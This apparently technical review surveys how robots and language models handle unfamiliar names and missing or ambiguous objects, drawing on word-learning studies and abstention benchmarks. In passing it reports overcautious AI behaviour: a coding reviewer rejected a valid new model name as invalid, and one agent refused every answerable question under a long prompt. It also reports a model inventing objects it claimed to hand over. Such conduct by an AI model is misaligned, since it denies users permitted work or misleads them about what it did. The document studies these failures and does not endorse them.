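Gemini 2.0 drew no box for the novel word nearly 90% of the time. The ME score leaves out those trials, so Gemini's score covers only about a tenth of its trials and shows little about its usual behavior. CogVLM always drew a box. According to Thai and colleagues, the models differ because CogVLM was trained on data that gave a location for every object mentioned, while Gemini's training put more weight on avoiding made-up answers.

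Gemini's silence could have been caution, since "dax" is not an English word and the question doesn't establish that the room contains a dax. In scenes with two novel objects, a description of their positions raised Gemini's rate of correct boxes from about 2% to about 29%, the largest improvement of any model. A model that couldn't detect the shapes would not have improved that much.

However, Gemini failed to box the right object about 71% of the time when given the description. When it drew no box, we can't tell whether it was uncertain about the word, missed the object or had trouble with the answer format. If a robot silently stays where it is, the person also gets no explanation or question from it.

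MEBench includes a novel word only when a novel object is present, so every silence counts as a missed answer and CogVLM is never penalized for always drawing a box. In a kitchen where the dax is in a closed drawer, a robot that always chose an object could bring a cup instead. A fairer test of caution would also ask for a dax in scenes with no unfamiliar object, where a cautious model should be silent more often than in scenes with one.

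Thai and colleagues also tried listing the objects in the prompt: "There are three objects in the scene: a dog, a cat, and a dax." This raised every model's ME score, although the list did not match the names to the objects. The list supplies two premises of the exclusion inference, that the dax is in view and that the dog and the cat go by other names.

A robot could write part of this list itself by naming everything it recognizes on the counter before looking for the dax. But it should not add "and a dax", because it doesn't know that there is one.

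### Being told the name

Sometimes a robot doesn't need to infer what a dax is because a person has already shown it one. Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, built a simulated agent that could learn a name from one such introduction. The agent explored a virtual room with three objects, and each time it looked at one, the simulator named the object, as in "This is a dax". The simulator then rearranged the objects and told the agent to pick up one of them. The names changed each round, so the agent had to remember the ones it had just been given.

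The best versions chose correctly 98% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They learned each name from one introduction, but only after about a billion steps of practice at this kind of task. They also needed a memory that could use words to look up what the agent had seen, and extra training in reconstructing its observations. Without the extra training, every design stayed at about chance. With it, the designs without such a memory averaged only 61% and 64%.

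An agent trained with 20 different objects did almost as well with new ones, but it was less reliable in other unfamiliar conditions. An agent trained with three objects was right about 70% of the time with five and 50% with eight. When it had to pick up a different example of the kind of object it had seen, it succeeded about 55% of the time, although training on such cases raised this to 88%.

In another experiment, the agent had to put a newly named object on a bed or in a box. It already knew words like "put" and "box" from long training, and it had just learned "dax". After practising similar tasks, it carried out commands like "put the dax in the box" almost perfectly. An agent that had practised only picking up newly named objects still did much better than chance.

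The simulator had named every object, so the agent knew that the dax was in the room and which object it was, and did not have to infer what "dax" meant. The dogs that learned names during play were in a similar position, but a robot hearing "dax" for the first time has only the word and the scene. Hill and colleagues did not test what their agent would do with a name it had not heard.

In most of the experiments, the agent earned a small reward for visiting each object and hearing its name. Without that reward, it could still learn the task if it received a bonus for observations that differed from those in its memory, which encouraged it to look for new names. A household robot could likewise ask what unfamiliar gadgets are called while it puts away the dishes, so that it knows more of their names when someone asks for the dax.

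## Things out of view or outside what the agent knows

If a person keeps the dax in a drawer, a robot won't find it on the counter, even if the robot has learned the name of every gadget there. Exclusion and pragmatic inference only help the robot choose among the objects it is considering. If the dax isn't one of them, careful reasoning may only make the robot more confident in the wrong object.

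The dax can be missing from the candidate set for two reasons. The robot may know what a dax is but not see one, as when someone asks for a spoon and the spoons are in the dishwasher. Or it may have no concept of a dax, even if one is in plain view. Robotics researchers call this lack of a concept unawareness.

Being unaware of a possibility differs from doubting it. A robot that knows about peelers can estimate a 10% chance that a drawer holds one, then raise that estimate when something rattles inside. A robot with no concept of a peeler has no estimate to raise. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the robot sees. The robot therefore needs a way to add possibilities as well as weigh them.

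### Leaving room for something else

Tucker, Aksaray and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Unknown Groundings for Natural Language Interaction with Mobile Robots*, add placeholders to the candidate set. They started from an existing model that splits a command like "move to the cube" into phrases and decides which object, place or action each phrase matches. Roboticists call this grounding the phrase. For one phrase and one object, the probability of a match is:

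p(match) = exp(*s*₁) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₀)]

Here *s*₁ is the sum of the learned weights of the features that apply if the two match, and *s*₀ is the sum for those that apply if they don't. A feature is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the phrase contains the word "cube".

The original model has fixed lists of words and object types. The new version treats any noun missing from the robot's word list as unknown. The vision system picks out objects by their edges and runs a separate classifier for each known type. If no classifier accepts an object with enough confidence, the object counts as unknown too.

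The model then learns in training that unknown nouns tend to go with unknown objects. If that combination has a weight of 2 in favour of a match and no other feature applies, the unnamed utensil's probability of being the dax is e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If an unknown noun and a known object have a weight of −2, the cup's probability is about 12%. Children are said to follow a similar principle when they look for something nameless to go with a new name.

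After looking at the scene, the robot also adds hypothesised groundings, which are imaginary objects marked as out of view. It adds one for each type of object it knows and one of unknown type. Its next action depends on which kind of object best fits the phrase.

| Command and scene | Best match | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "The spoon", with a spoon on the counter | Known type, in view | Goes to the spoon |
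| "The spoon", with no spoon in sight | Known type, out of view | Looks around until it sees a spoon, then goes to it |
| "The dax", with an unnamed utensil on the counter | Unknown type, in view | Goes to the utensil and saves "dax" as its name |
| "The dax", with only familiar things in sight | Unknown type, out of view | Looks around until it sees something it can't classify or has searched the whole area |

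Tucker and colleagues tested the model in simulated scenes with eight types of object in three colours. About 87% of the objects lay outside the robot's first view. People recruited online wrote 390 instructions, such as "go near the red traffic safety cone". The robot started out knowing only cubes, spheres and cylinders. In each of 30 trials, it received ten instructions in a row.

By the end of every trial, the agent knew at least six of the eight types, and in 10% of trials it knew all eight. This was about as many as it could have learned, since ten random instructions seldom mention every type. It matched 70% to 90% of the instructions correctly, depending on how far into the trial it was.

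The original model, which had a fixed list of object types, matched 30 of 100 commands correctly, all of them with familiar nouns. Of the 65 commands with an unfamiliar noun, it found no match for 48, which left the robot doing nothing. For the other 17, it chose a wrong object that it already knew.

The new model made most of its errors in scenes with several unknown objects, where it had to rely on words like "green" to choose between them. Tucker and colleagues say that the robot must ask when such clues are missing. Each possible object had only a 15% chance of appearing in a scene, so the robot probably faced few competing unknowns, and a real kitchen drawer would be much harder.

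They also ran the model on a small wheeled robot. It knew a jar and a can, and it was facing a box it did not know. A bowl of fruit, also unknown, stood outside its view. When told to "move to the box", it drove to the box and learned the word. When told to "move to the jar", it turned on the spot until the jar came into view. When told to "move to the fruits", it turned until it saw something it couldn't classify, which was the bowl.

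The order of the commands probably mattered a lot. If the researchers had asked for the fruits first, the robot would presumably have driven to the box, the only unknown object in view, and saved "fruits" as its name. The model can represent the possibility that the object is elsewhere, but it learned how much weight to give that possibility from just 55 instructions. Tucker and colleagues describe its learning as myopic, because it retrains on its best current match even though later evidence may make that match less likely. The robot that saved its guess about the metal gadget as a fact had the same weakness.

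### Remembering what is in the next room

A robot that has explored the house beforehand can do better than turn on the spot. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for requests like "Bring me that" when the object, the user or both are out of the robot's view. The robot first explores a home-like room and maps the objects in it. In the experiment, the map held 114 objects of 39 kinds, so the robot could choose from many more objects than its camera showed at any moment.

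When the user speaks, the system gives each object on the map three probabilities and multiplies them. The first reflects how well the object fits the words. The second depends on which Japanese word for "this" or "that" the user says, since Japanese has different words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. The third depends on where the user is pointing. If the user is behind the robot, microphones estimate the direction of the voice and the robot turns to see the gesture. A language model then examines the five most likely objects and either picks one or asks one question.

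The system chose the right object for 53% of 90 requests. When the request described the object, as in "Bring me that stuffed pig", it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 37% for "Bring me that". A person in the robot's place was right 86% of the time without asking a question and 98% of the time after asking one. The robot often asked poor questions. When it couldn't narrow down the object, it kept asking what the object was used for.

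Turning towards the voice raised the system's success rate from 32% to 53% when the user was out of view. But the microphones gave the right direction in every trial, and Oyama and colleagues assumed that the robot could see the user's pose once it had turned, so results might be worse in a noisy home.

The map gives the robot more candidate objects, but the set is still fixed. Oyama and colleagues report that the system can fail when an object is missing from the map or has moved since the robot made the map. If a peeler was in a closed drawer during the tour, the map would not include it, and the robot would choose the most probable of the objects it had recorded.

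### Descriptions that are only partly familiar

People often say where an unfamiliar thing is by relating it to something familiar. If a robot hears "the dax in the garage cupboard" and knows the cupboard, it can start there even though it has never encountered a dax. Williams and Scheutz, in *POWER*, call this task open-world reference resolution and present an algorithm for it. "Open-world" means that the agent doesn't assume it knows about everything that exists.

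The algorithm would handle the request in these steps:

1. It looks for two things in its records, a dax and a garage cupboard, with the dax in the cupboard. It multiplies the probabilities that each part of the description is true, and discards a pair when the product falls below a threshold, such as 10%.
2. If no pair survives, it drops the dax and every condition that mentions it, and looks for the cupboard alone.
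3. If it finds the cupboard, it creates a new record for the dax and notes that the dax is in that cupboard.

The robot can then discuss the dax, or plan a route to it, before it has seen one. A placeholder that could be anywhere would be much less useful.

The algorithm drops the dax before the cupboard because speakers usually describe a new thing by its relation to something they expect the listener to know. To test this, Williams and Scheutz gave 40 people notes about 17 acquaintances. Some of the notes were uncertain ("Might be the daughter of Frank Roberts"). The participants then had to say whom each of 16 descriptions referred to and whether that person was already in the notes. The algorithm received the same information in logical form.

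For 14 of the 16 descriptions, the algorithm's answers included the one people gave most often. It sometimes returned several answers, which made a match easier. Given "the Wells boy's girlfriend", for example, it returned one answer for each of three brothers.

The algorithm's failures came from descriptions that identified something known by its relation to something unknown. The notes mentioned a Kristy but nobody called Marion. On reading "Marion's daughter Kristy", most people kept the Kristy they knew and added Marion. The algorithm dropped Kristy first, still couldn't find Marion, and created new records for both. In a kitchen, "the dax's lid" might cause the same problem if the robot knows the lid but not the dax.

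Williams and Scheutz argue that wrongly creating a new record for someone the robot already knows is a better mistake than matching a description to the wrong person. If the robot learns that the new Kristy is the Kristy it already knew, it can merge the two records. If it has treated two people as one, it has to work out which facts belong to whom, which it can do only if it has kept track of where each fact came from. This is a good argument about keeping records, but a robot also acts on its records. If it wrongly decides that the dax is a new object, it may search the garage while the dax is in front of it.

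### Lacking the concept

An algorithm that adds a new person called Kristy already has the concepts of a person and a daughter. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) instead covers tasks in which the robot lacks a concept that the instruction depends on. Its main example is "Put the two granny smith apples inside a basket". All the apples are in plain view, but the robot has never learned what a Granny Smith is. The paper's object detector found every apple when given the phrase "granny smith apple", and found nothing when given just "granny smith".

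If the robot interpreted a new word by ruling out objects it can already name, it would have nothing left, because every object on the table already has a name, such as "apple" or "basket". Several concepts can also apply to one object. The same fruit can be an apple, a Granny Smith and green. The robot can't know in advance which new concepts will overlap with its old ones, so Rubavicius and colleagues have it keep a separate yes-or-no belief about each object for each concept, without assuming that concepts exclude each other.

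The robot detects a gap in its knowledge when an instruction contains a word missing from its vocabulary. It adds the word and, if it has no other evidence, gives each object a 50% chance of matching it. Checking for new words does not catch familiar words that the robot has misunderstood. If it wrongly believes that only red apples are apples, "bring me the apples" contains no new words. The robot discovers the mistake when the user corrects it, because the correction contradicts something it was confident about.

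SECURE also works out what the user's words imply, for example that "the two granny smith apples" means there are exactly two. The robot considers every combination of beliefs that fits what it has heard and adds up the probabilities of those in which a given apple is a Granny Smith. With six apples and no other evidence, this gives the following figures:

| What the robot has heard | Possible combinations | Chance for each apple still in doubt |
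|---|---|---|
| Only the new word | 64 | 50% |
| "The two granny smith apples" | 15 | 33% |
| The same instruction, then "No" after it picks up a wrong apple | 10 | 40% |
| The same instruction, then one example of a Granny Smith | 5 | 20% |
| The same instruction, then both Granny Smiths | 1 | None in doubt |

A robot that ignored the word "two" would still give each remaining apple a 50% chance of being a granny smith after seeing an example. The form of its question therefore matters. With "show me a granny smith," the robot gets one example, while with "show me the two granny smiths," it also learns that the other four apples are something else.

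An agent can learn more from a correction than its literal words state. Suppose a user asks a robot for a Granny Smith, the robot picks up an apple, and the user says, "No. This is a golden delicious." The robot learns that the apple is a Golden Delicious, which may be another new concept. Even without a rule that an apple can belong to only one variety, it also concludes that the apple is not a Granny Smith, because the user would not have objected to the right one.

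The robot's conclusion depends on what it was doing. If the user points at an apple and says, "No. This is a granny smith" after the robot announces that it has finished, the robot infers that the apple should be in the basket and isn't. After each update, it separately averages the visual features of the likely Granny Smiths and the likely non-examples, then judges new apples by comparing them with the two averages.

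Rubavicius and colleagues compared three versions of the agent. The simplest could only take corrections, the second could also ask questions, and the full version could do both and work out their implications. In a simulation with coloured and patterned blocks, the full version was on average 5% better than the second at identifying the things named in the instructions, and 10% better than the simplest.

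They then tried the apple task on a real robot arm, in four scenes presented in every possible order. The robot started from the object detector's scores instead of 50%. Over the four tasks, the full version averaged 3.6 penalty points for questions and corrections, compared with 7.5 for the simpler version and 7.7 for the one that only took corrections. The full version usually asked to see both Granny Smiths before it touched anything. The simpler version often asked for one example, then picked up wrong apples and needed several corrections.

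But the agent lost one point each time it asked to see both apples, so the full version was still getting help on nearly every task. At the start of a task, it scored 52% at identifying Granny Smiths, against 45% and 51% for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment therefore shows that the agent got useful information from people efficiently, but gives weaker evidence that it learned to recognize the apples for itself.

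The method also assumes that the user is cooperative and that corrections are reliable. Considering every combination takes far more computation as the number of objects grows, since one concept has 64 possible combinations with six apples and more than a million with 20. Rubavicius and colleagues expect larger scenes to need approximations.

### Asking to be taught

Rosie, an agent that moves foam blocks with a robot arm, looks up each word in its memory to find the colour, shape, position or task that goes with it (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016, *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents*). If the search fails, Rosie asks its instructor for an example instead of guessing.

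Rosie runs on Soar, a general architecture for building agents. When a Soar agent lacks knowledge it needs, it reaches what Soar's designers call an impasse, so it sets the task aside and starts a smaller one to fill the gap. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the instruction "Store the orange triangle". Rosie asks what sort of property "orange" is, learns that it is a colour, and gets an example. It then asks what the goal of "store" is. The answer contains the word "in", which Rosie doesn't know either, so it has to learn that before returning to "store". Finally, the instructor talks it through the steps.

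The number of examples it needed depended on the kind of word. It named every colour correctly after one example of each. Sizes took an average of 1.5 examples each, and shapes took about 13 for 96% accuracy. Spatial words such as "left" and "near" took about three examples each for 94% accuracy. After two examples of moving one thing to the right of another, it could carry out all 64 versions of that command.

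This is much faster than the billion steps of practice the simulated agent took to learn names in a virtual room, partly because Rosie's designers supplied some of the knowledge in advance. Its camera software already measures colour, size and shape, and the agent knows from the start that these are properties. If "dax" meant "fragile", the agent would have nothing to attach the word to, however long the instructor explained it. So an agent that asks about unfamiliar words can still not know what kind of answer it needs.

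Rosie also sometimes asks the wrong question. If it knows "red" and "cylinder" but finds no red cylinder on the table, it assumes it lacks knowledge and asks for a training example, even though the cylinder might be in a cupboard. Tucker and colleagues' robot would go and look for it, because it distinguishes a known type of object that is out of view from an unknown type. But when a word is unknown, Rosie gets its meaning from a person rather than saving a guess as a name, as that robot does. Rosie therefore has to ask even when there is only one gadget on the counter that it has no name for and the guess would probably be right.

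### Names newer than the training data

Language models learn from text collected up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, but people go on using them for months or years afterwards. A model may be unaware of a product released in that time, and the product's name often looks like a mistaken version of an older one.

In June 2025, a developer complained on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool, in a post titled *FALSE BUG*, that Cursor's automatic reviewer had rejected a new model name in their program, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". The reviewer called the name invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and warned that the program would fail. It also described the switch from an older Claude model as an error. On Google's forum, a user complained in *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant* that they had to check every day whether the assistant had changed everything back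 to old models.

These are individual complaints, but Google also tells developers in its documentation that coding agents often suggest discontinued models and outdated packages because their training data has a cutoff date.

The reviewer's mistake was to treat its list of Claude models as complete. An agent that does this allows no chance of a new release, so it will "correct" the name of one every time. Suppose an agent knows of three versions of a program called Dax, its knowledge is a year old, and the user asks for "Dax 4". Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that version 4 has come out since, that 30% of requests would name it if it had, and that 1% of requests say "4" by mistake. A new version then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and a mistake has a weight of 0.01, so there is a 95% chance that the user means a real new version. These figures are invented, but the conclusion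 doesn't depend much on them. Even if the chance of a new release were only 5%, there would still be a 60% chance that the user meant the new version.

In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) measured how often Google's own models rely on what they already know. They gave the models 117 programming tasks involving the Gemini service and failed any answer that used one of Google's old software packages. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%.

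They then gave the models a short guide listing the current models and packages, and a tool for fetching the documentation. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 96.6%. The model could evidently use the new package once it knew about it. Newer models have since replaced these, but each new model has a cutoff too. Schmid and McDonald point out that users have to update such guides by hand, and that an outdated one left on someone's computer could do more harm than good.

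A model's knowledge becomes unreliable well before its cutoff. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined which software library versions ten models specified in their code. The typical version was between 9 and 31 months older than the model's cutoff, probably because older versions appear much more often in the training data. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found that most models became less accurate on newer library versions when the functions had changed, but not when they had stayed the same.

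An agent with a search tool can look up an unfamiliar name, but it first has to notice that the name is unfamiliar. Tucker and colleagues' robot checks each noun against a list of known words. A language model has no such list, and "Dax 4" looks much like names it has seen thousands of times. *LibEvoBench* similarly notes that coding agents consult documentation only when they recognize a gap in their knowledge.

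Some requests contain no unfamiliar name but still refer to something the model may not know. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people asking for code that used the "latest" version of a library. In three cases the model mentioned its knowledge cutoff before making suggestions, and in the others it gave no warning. One user who got no warning ran into errors, eventually worked out that the library version was outdated, and sent the model a link to the official documentation.

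Checking for new words would not have helped, because "latest" is an ordinary word, even though what it refers to changes with every release. An agent could instead compare today's date with its training cutoff and treat any request for something current as a reason to look it up. Google goes further and suggests instructing coding agents to consult the live documentation before writing any Gemini code, whether or not anything in the request looks new.

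## Noticing that nothing fits, or that several things do

An agent that relies only on exclusion can't tell when the thing a person wants is absent. If someone asks a robot for "the dax" and it finds one utensil on the counter that it has no name for, it will bring that utensil even if the dax is in a closed drawer.

Most word-learning experiments can't reveal this problem, because the child has to choose one of the objects and the right one is always there. Suppose the dax is in the drawer for 10 requests out of 100 and is the unnamed utensil for the other 90. A robot that always brings the utensil will be wrong 10 times, but an experimenter who tests it only on the other 90 requests will give it a perfect score. A better test includes cases in which the right answer is "none of these" and lets the listener say so.

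### Giving children a "none of these" option

*Blank Comparison Analysis of Emergent Symbolic Mapping by Young Children* (Wilkinson and McIlvane, 1997) gave eight children a way to answer that a word matched none of the pictures shown. *Emergent Word-Object Mapping by Children* (Costa, McIlvane and colleagues, 2001) repeated the method with 52 Brazilian children aged 3 to 13. The children first practised on a touchscreen with pictures of a dog, a house and a tree. Each trial showed two of the pictures and a grey square, and the child had to touch the square if the word matched neither picture. The square was the right answer in half the trials.

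The researchers then introduced invented words. When the computer said "pafe" and showed a familiar picture, an unfamiliar one and the square, all 17 children under six chose the unfamiliar picture. When it said "xede" and showed two familiar pictures and the square, all 17 touched the square. So if the counter held only a cup and a spoon, young children would probably say that the dax wasn't there, as long as they knew they could give that answer.

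The children did much worse when another unfamiliar object replaced the right one. After matching "zigo" to an unfamiliar picture, they heard the word again, but the screen now showed a tree, a different unfamiliar picture and the square. A child who had learned what a zigo looked like should have touched the square. In a similar test, the unfamiliar picture stayed the same but the word changed. In these two tests, 14 of the 17 children chose the unfamiliar picture. The 35 older children touched the square only about one time in six.

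The children may have forgotten the first zigo, since young children forget most names they work out by exclusion. They may also have thought the second picture showed another kind of zigo, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Either way, one unfamiliar picture stopped most of them from answering "none of these", even though that answer had been right in half of the practice trials. A robot with a stored picture of the real dax has an advantage, because it can compare the utensil with the picture before bringing it.

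### A dolphin that reported missing objects

In 1985, Louis Herman and Paul Forestell tested whether a bottlenose dolphin named Akeakamai could report that a named object was absent (Herman, 2010, *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition*). She had already learned gestures for objects and actions. Her trainer made the gesture for an object, such as a hoop, then one that meant a question. She pressed a paddle on her right if the object was in her tank and one on her left if it wasn't.

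With one object in the tank, she was right on 92% of the 36 trials in which the trainer asked about that object and 94% of the 18 trials in which the trainer asked about a different one. With three objects in the tank, these figures fell to 72% and 78%. Guessing would have given 50%.

Reporting absence gets harder as the number of objects grows, because the listener has to reject every one of them. If Akeakamai had a 6% chance of mistaking any one object for the object named, she would correctly reject all three objects 83% of the time (0.94³). A robot with a 1% chance of making this mistake with each object would wrongly find a match on a counter with 20 objects about 18% of the time. This can't fully explain Akeakamai's results, since she also got worse at reporting objects that were present, perhaps because three objects were harder to keep track of.

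She also declined impossible commands. When the trainer told her to take a tank window to a surfboard, she usually stayed where she was and stared at the trainer. Less often, she took something else to the surfboard, but she never tried to move the window. In another test, her trainers asked her to take one object to a second object that was missing from the tank. She carried the first object to the "no" paddle, which nobody had taught her to do. This was more useful than a plain "no" because it showed which object she couldn't find.

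### Robots that act whatever the instruction

A robot can't decline a request for a missing object if the instruction has little effect on what it does. This is a problem for some vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes one that had learned to pick up salad dressing and put it in a basket. With the salad dressing removed, the arm still went to where it usually was and grasped at the air. With the instruction replaced by a string of letters such as "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still picked up the salad dressing, and it would presumably have done the same for "Bring me the dax".

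Some of these models hardly need an instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a model called OFT completed 96% of its trials on one set of simulated tasks when the instruction was blank. On the same tasks, another model, SmolVLA, succeeded 89% of the time with instructions and never without them. If a scene always appears with the same task, a model can learn the task from the scene alone, so fetching the right object is poor evidence that the model used the instruction.

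Even when the words do affect how the arm moves, they may direct it to where the requested object was during training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the requested object with another one. Five of six models then closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now was. The sixth usually did so too, but reached the right object in 42 of 200 trials.

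*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test of whether a robot notices that nothing fits its instruction. The robot sees one object, is asked for another, and succeeds only if it picks up nothing. The researchers also ran ordinary picking tasks, which matter because a robot that couldn't pick anything up would get a perfect score on the first test.

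### How often planning models decline

Other robots use a vision-language model to plan in words before they move, so the model can reply that something is wrong with the request. Yeke and colleagues built a benchmark called RoboAbstention to measure how often models do this. They collected 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and had a vision-language model list the objects in each image and some that would be out of place there. A program then filled in templates from these lists to produce instructions such as "pick up the red bowl".

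This produced 6,069 instructions in eight categories, and a robot should abstain on all of them. Some instructions have a missing or ambiguous referent. Others are vague ("Move that over there"), depend on personal taste ("Hand me my favorite drink") or contradict themselves. The rest ask for something physically impossible, require a sense the robot lacks, or assume something false, such as that a monitor is on when it is off.

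Another model classified each response as an abstention or a plan to act. Its labels matched those of human judges for 97.5% of a sample of 200 responses. The table shows how often each model abstained.

| Model | Missing referent | Ambiguous referent | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 6.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 2.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
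| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| All six models | 41.3% | 2.6% | 20.5% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since, so the exact rates are out of date. But the gap between missing and ambiguous referents is large for every model except GPT-5.4, which rarely abstained in either case. The gap probably exists because a search for a missing object ends without a match, which signals a problem, whereas a model looking for "the red bowl" can find one and stop before noticing a second.

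Yeke and colleagues also had a model sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. The largest group was 964 arbitrary choices, such as moving the wooden block on the right when the instruction could have meant any of several blocks. In 702 responses, GPT-5.4 treated an object as clearly identified when its identity was uncertain. In another 430, it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box, and described handing it over.

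Larger models did no better. GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9% of the instructions, and its smaller versions Mini and Nano on 14.2% and 12.5%. More reasoning mostly made the results worse. Mini's rate fell to 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting, and its rate for missing objects fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons longer may find more ways around a problem instead of recognizing that it should stop.

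### Does the test measure good judgment?

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than changing the model. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained 18.2% of the time with the original prompt. Explaining in the prompt when to abstain raised the rate to 90.8%, and adding examples raised it to 93.6%. With the same changes, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3% and then 88.6%.

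The original prompt instructed the model to be "action-oriented" and to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task, without mentioning that it could decline. The low scores in the table therefore partly reflect those instructions. The new prompt listed reasons to abstain that closely matched the benchmark's eight categories, which probably made the test easier than real use would be.

A more serious problem is that RoboAbstention has no control instructions (ordinary requests that the robot should carry out), so a model that refused everything would score 100%. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the new prompt taught the models to recognize bad instructions or just made them refuse more often.

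Yeke and colleagues also scored some sensible plans as failures. They told their judge to count "I would first scan the area to locate it" as abstaining, yet they classed 287 of GPT-5.4's responses as failures because the model planned to search for something and then pick it up. In one, it planned to scan a desk for a missing note and pick it up once found, which is what a good assistant would do if the note might be under a book.

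If all 287 plans were reasonable, GPT-5.4's overall rate of acceptable responses would be 17.6% instead of 12.9%. If they also all concerned missing objects, its rate for that category would rise from 10.4% to about 33%. But the missing objects were chosen to be implausible, so searching for them would often waste time. A peeler that isn't on the kitchen counter is much more likely to be nearby than a rubber duck.

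This objection doesn't explain the results for ambiguous referents, because those objects are already in view. Some of the arbitrary choices may have been harmless, since a person who asks for "the red bowl" may be happy with either of two. But GPT-5.4 never abstained on the 420 ambiguous instructions, and the choice would surely have mattered in some of them.

### Counting needless refusals

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* includes the controls that RoboAbstention lacks. Its benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 ordinary questions about indoor scenes with 1,636 questions that a robot can't answer from what it has seen. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.79% of the unanswerable questions, while people abstained on 91.17%.

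As in RoboAbstention, the models had particular trouble with ambiguity. People abstained on 89% of questions like "What is on the white cabinet?" when there were several white cabinets. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 4%, and no model exceeded 11%. For questions with a false assumption, such as one about a teddy bear on a bed that had none, people abstained 94% of the time and Gemini 40%.

The controls make it possible to calculate needless refusals. The researchers report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were correct. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of ordinary questions that a model refused is:

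needless refusals = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 44.1% and a precision of 91.7%, so this comes to about 4%. It missed many unanswerable questions but rarely refused ordinary ones.

The researchers then tried two prompts on two other systems: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model tested on recorded videos, and HM-EQA, an agent that explores a building before answering. The short prompt said that a question might require abstention, and the long one listed the possible reasons in detail. The last column of the table comes from the formula above.

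| System and prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Refused ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original prompt | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, long prompt | 62% | 41% |
| HM-EQA, original prompt | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA, short prompt | 82% | 65% |
| HM-EQA, long prompt | 99% | 100% |

With the long prompt, HM-EQA refused every question it could have answered, yet it would have looked almost perfect on a test without answerable questions. This shows why an abstention rate of 90% means little without controls. The prompts in RoboAbstention may not have had the same effect, because the models were newer and the prompts also told them to act when the task was clear.

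Reasoning also made most models less willing to abstain on AbstainEQA. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, recall fell from 31% to 22%, and needless refusals fell from about 4% to 2%. The model abstained less on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so its lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning made it worse at telling them apart. Larger models did somewhat better within the Qwen families, but not within the GPT-5.4 family.

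Models trained on examples scored much higher, but they had learned that certain words, such as "who", often appear in unanswerable questions. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly decided whether to abstain 86.5% of the time. It still scored 85.9% with random images in place of the real ones, and a simple classifier that saw only the text of the questions scored the same. A robot trained this way might refuse every request for a dax because the word looked odd, even if someone had just shown it the dax.

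Failing to notice an ambiguous question can also waste time. In another test, an exploring agent processed an average of 51 camera frames for questions it should decline to answer, compared with 36 for ordinary ones. It also reached the right place less often for those questions, 61% of the time instead of 77%. Some searches ran longer and others stopped too early.

### Searching before reporting that something is missing

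A robot that can move shouldn't have to decide from one picture whether an object is absent. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, tested whether agents could search a room before deciding. They started with instructions to find objects in digital copies of real buildings. For each instruction, they wrote a second version that named a plausible object missing from the room, and used an object detector to check its absence. The main test had 718 pairs in ten buildings that the agents had not seen in training.

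An agent had to reach the right room and report either that it had found the object or that the object wasn't there. The best system, ROAM, used one model to reach the room and another to search it. The version with GPT-4o reached the room in 62.6% of trials, and reached it and gave the right report in 41.4% of all trials. Once in the room, it was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. DUET, an older navigation agent with an added "not found" option, was right about 63% of the time once it reached the room, so ROAM's advantage came mainly from reaching the room more often.

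Su and colleagues' main score also rewards a thorough but efficient search. They multiply each correct result by the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, and by a factor that shrinks if the search is much shorter or longer than a reference route. For example, an agent that reports correctly after seeing 80% of the objects and travelling twice as far as the reference gets 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. ROAM with the older GPT-3.5 had the highest average, at only 6.1%. The GPT-4o version gave more correct reports but scored 5.6%, because it travelled more than twice as far inside the room. Someone who mainly wants the right answer might still prefer the GPT-4o version.

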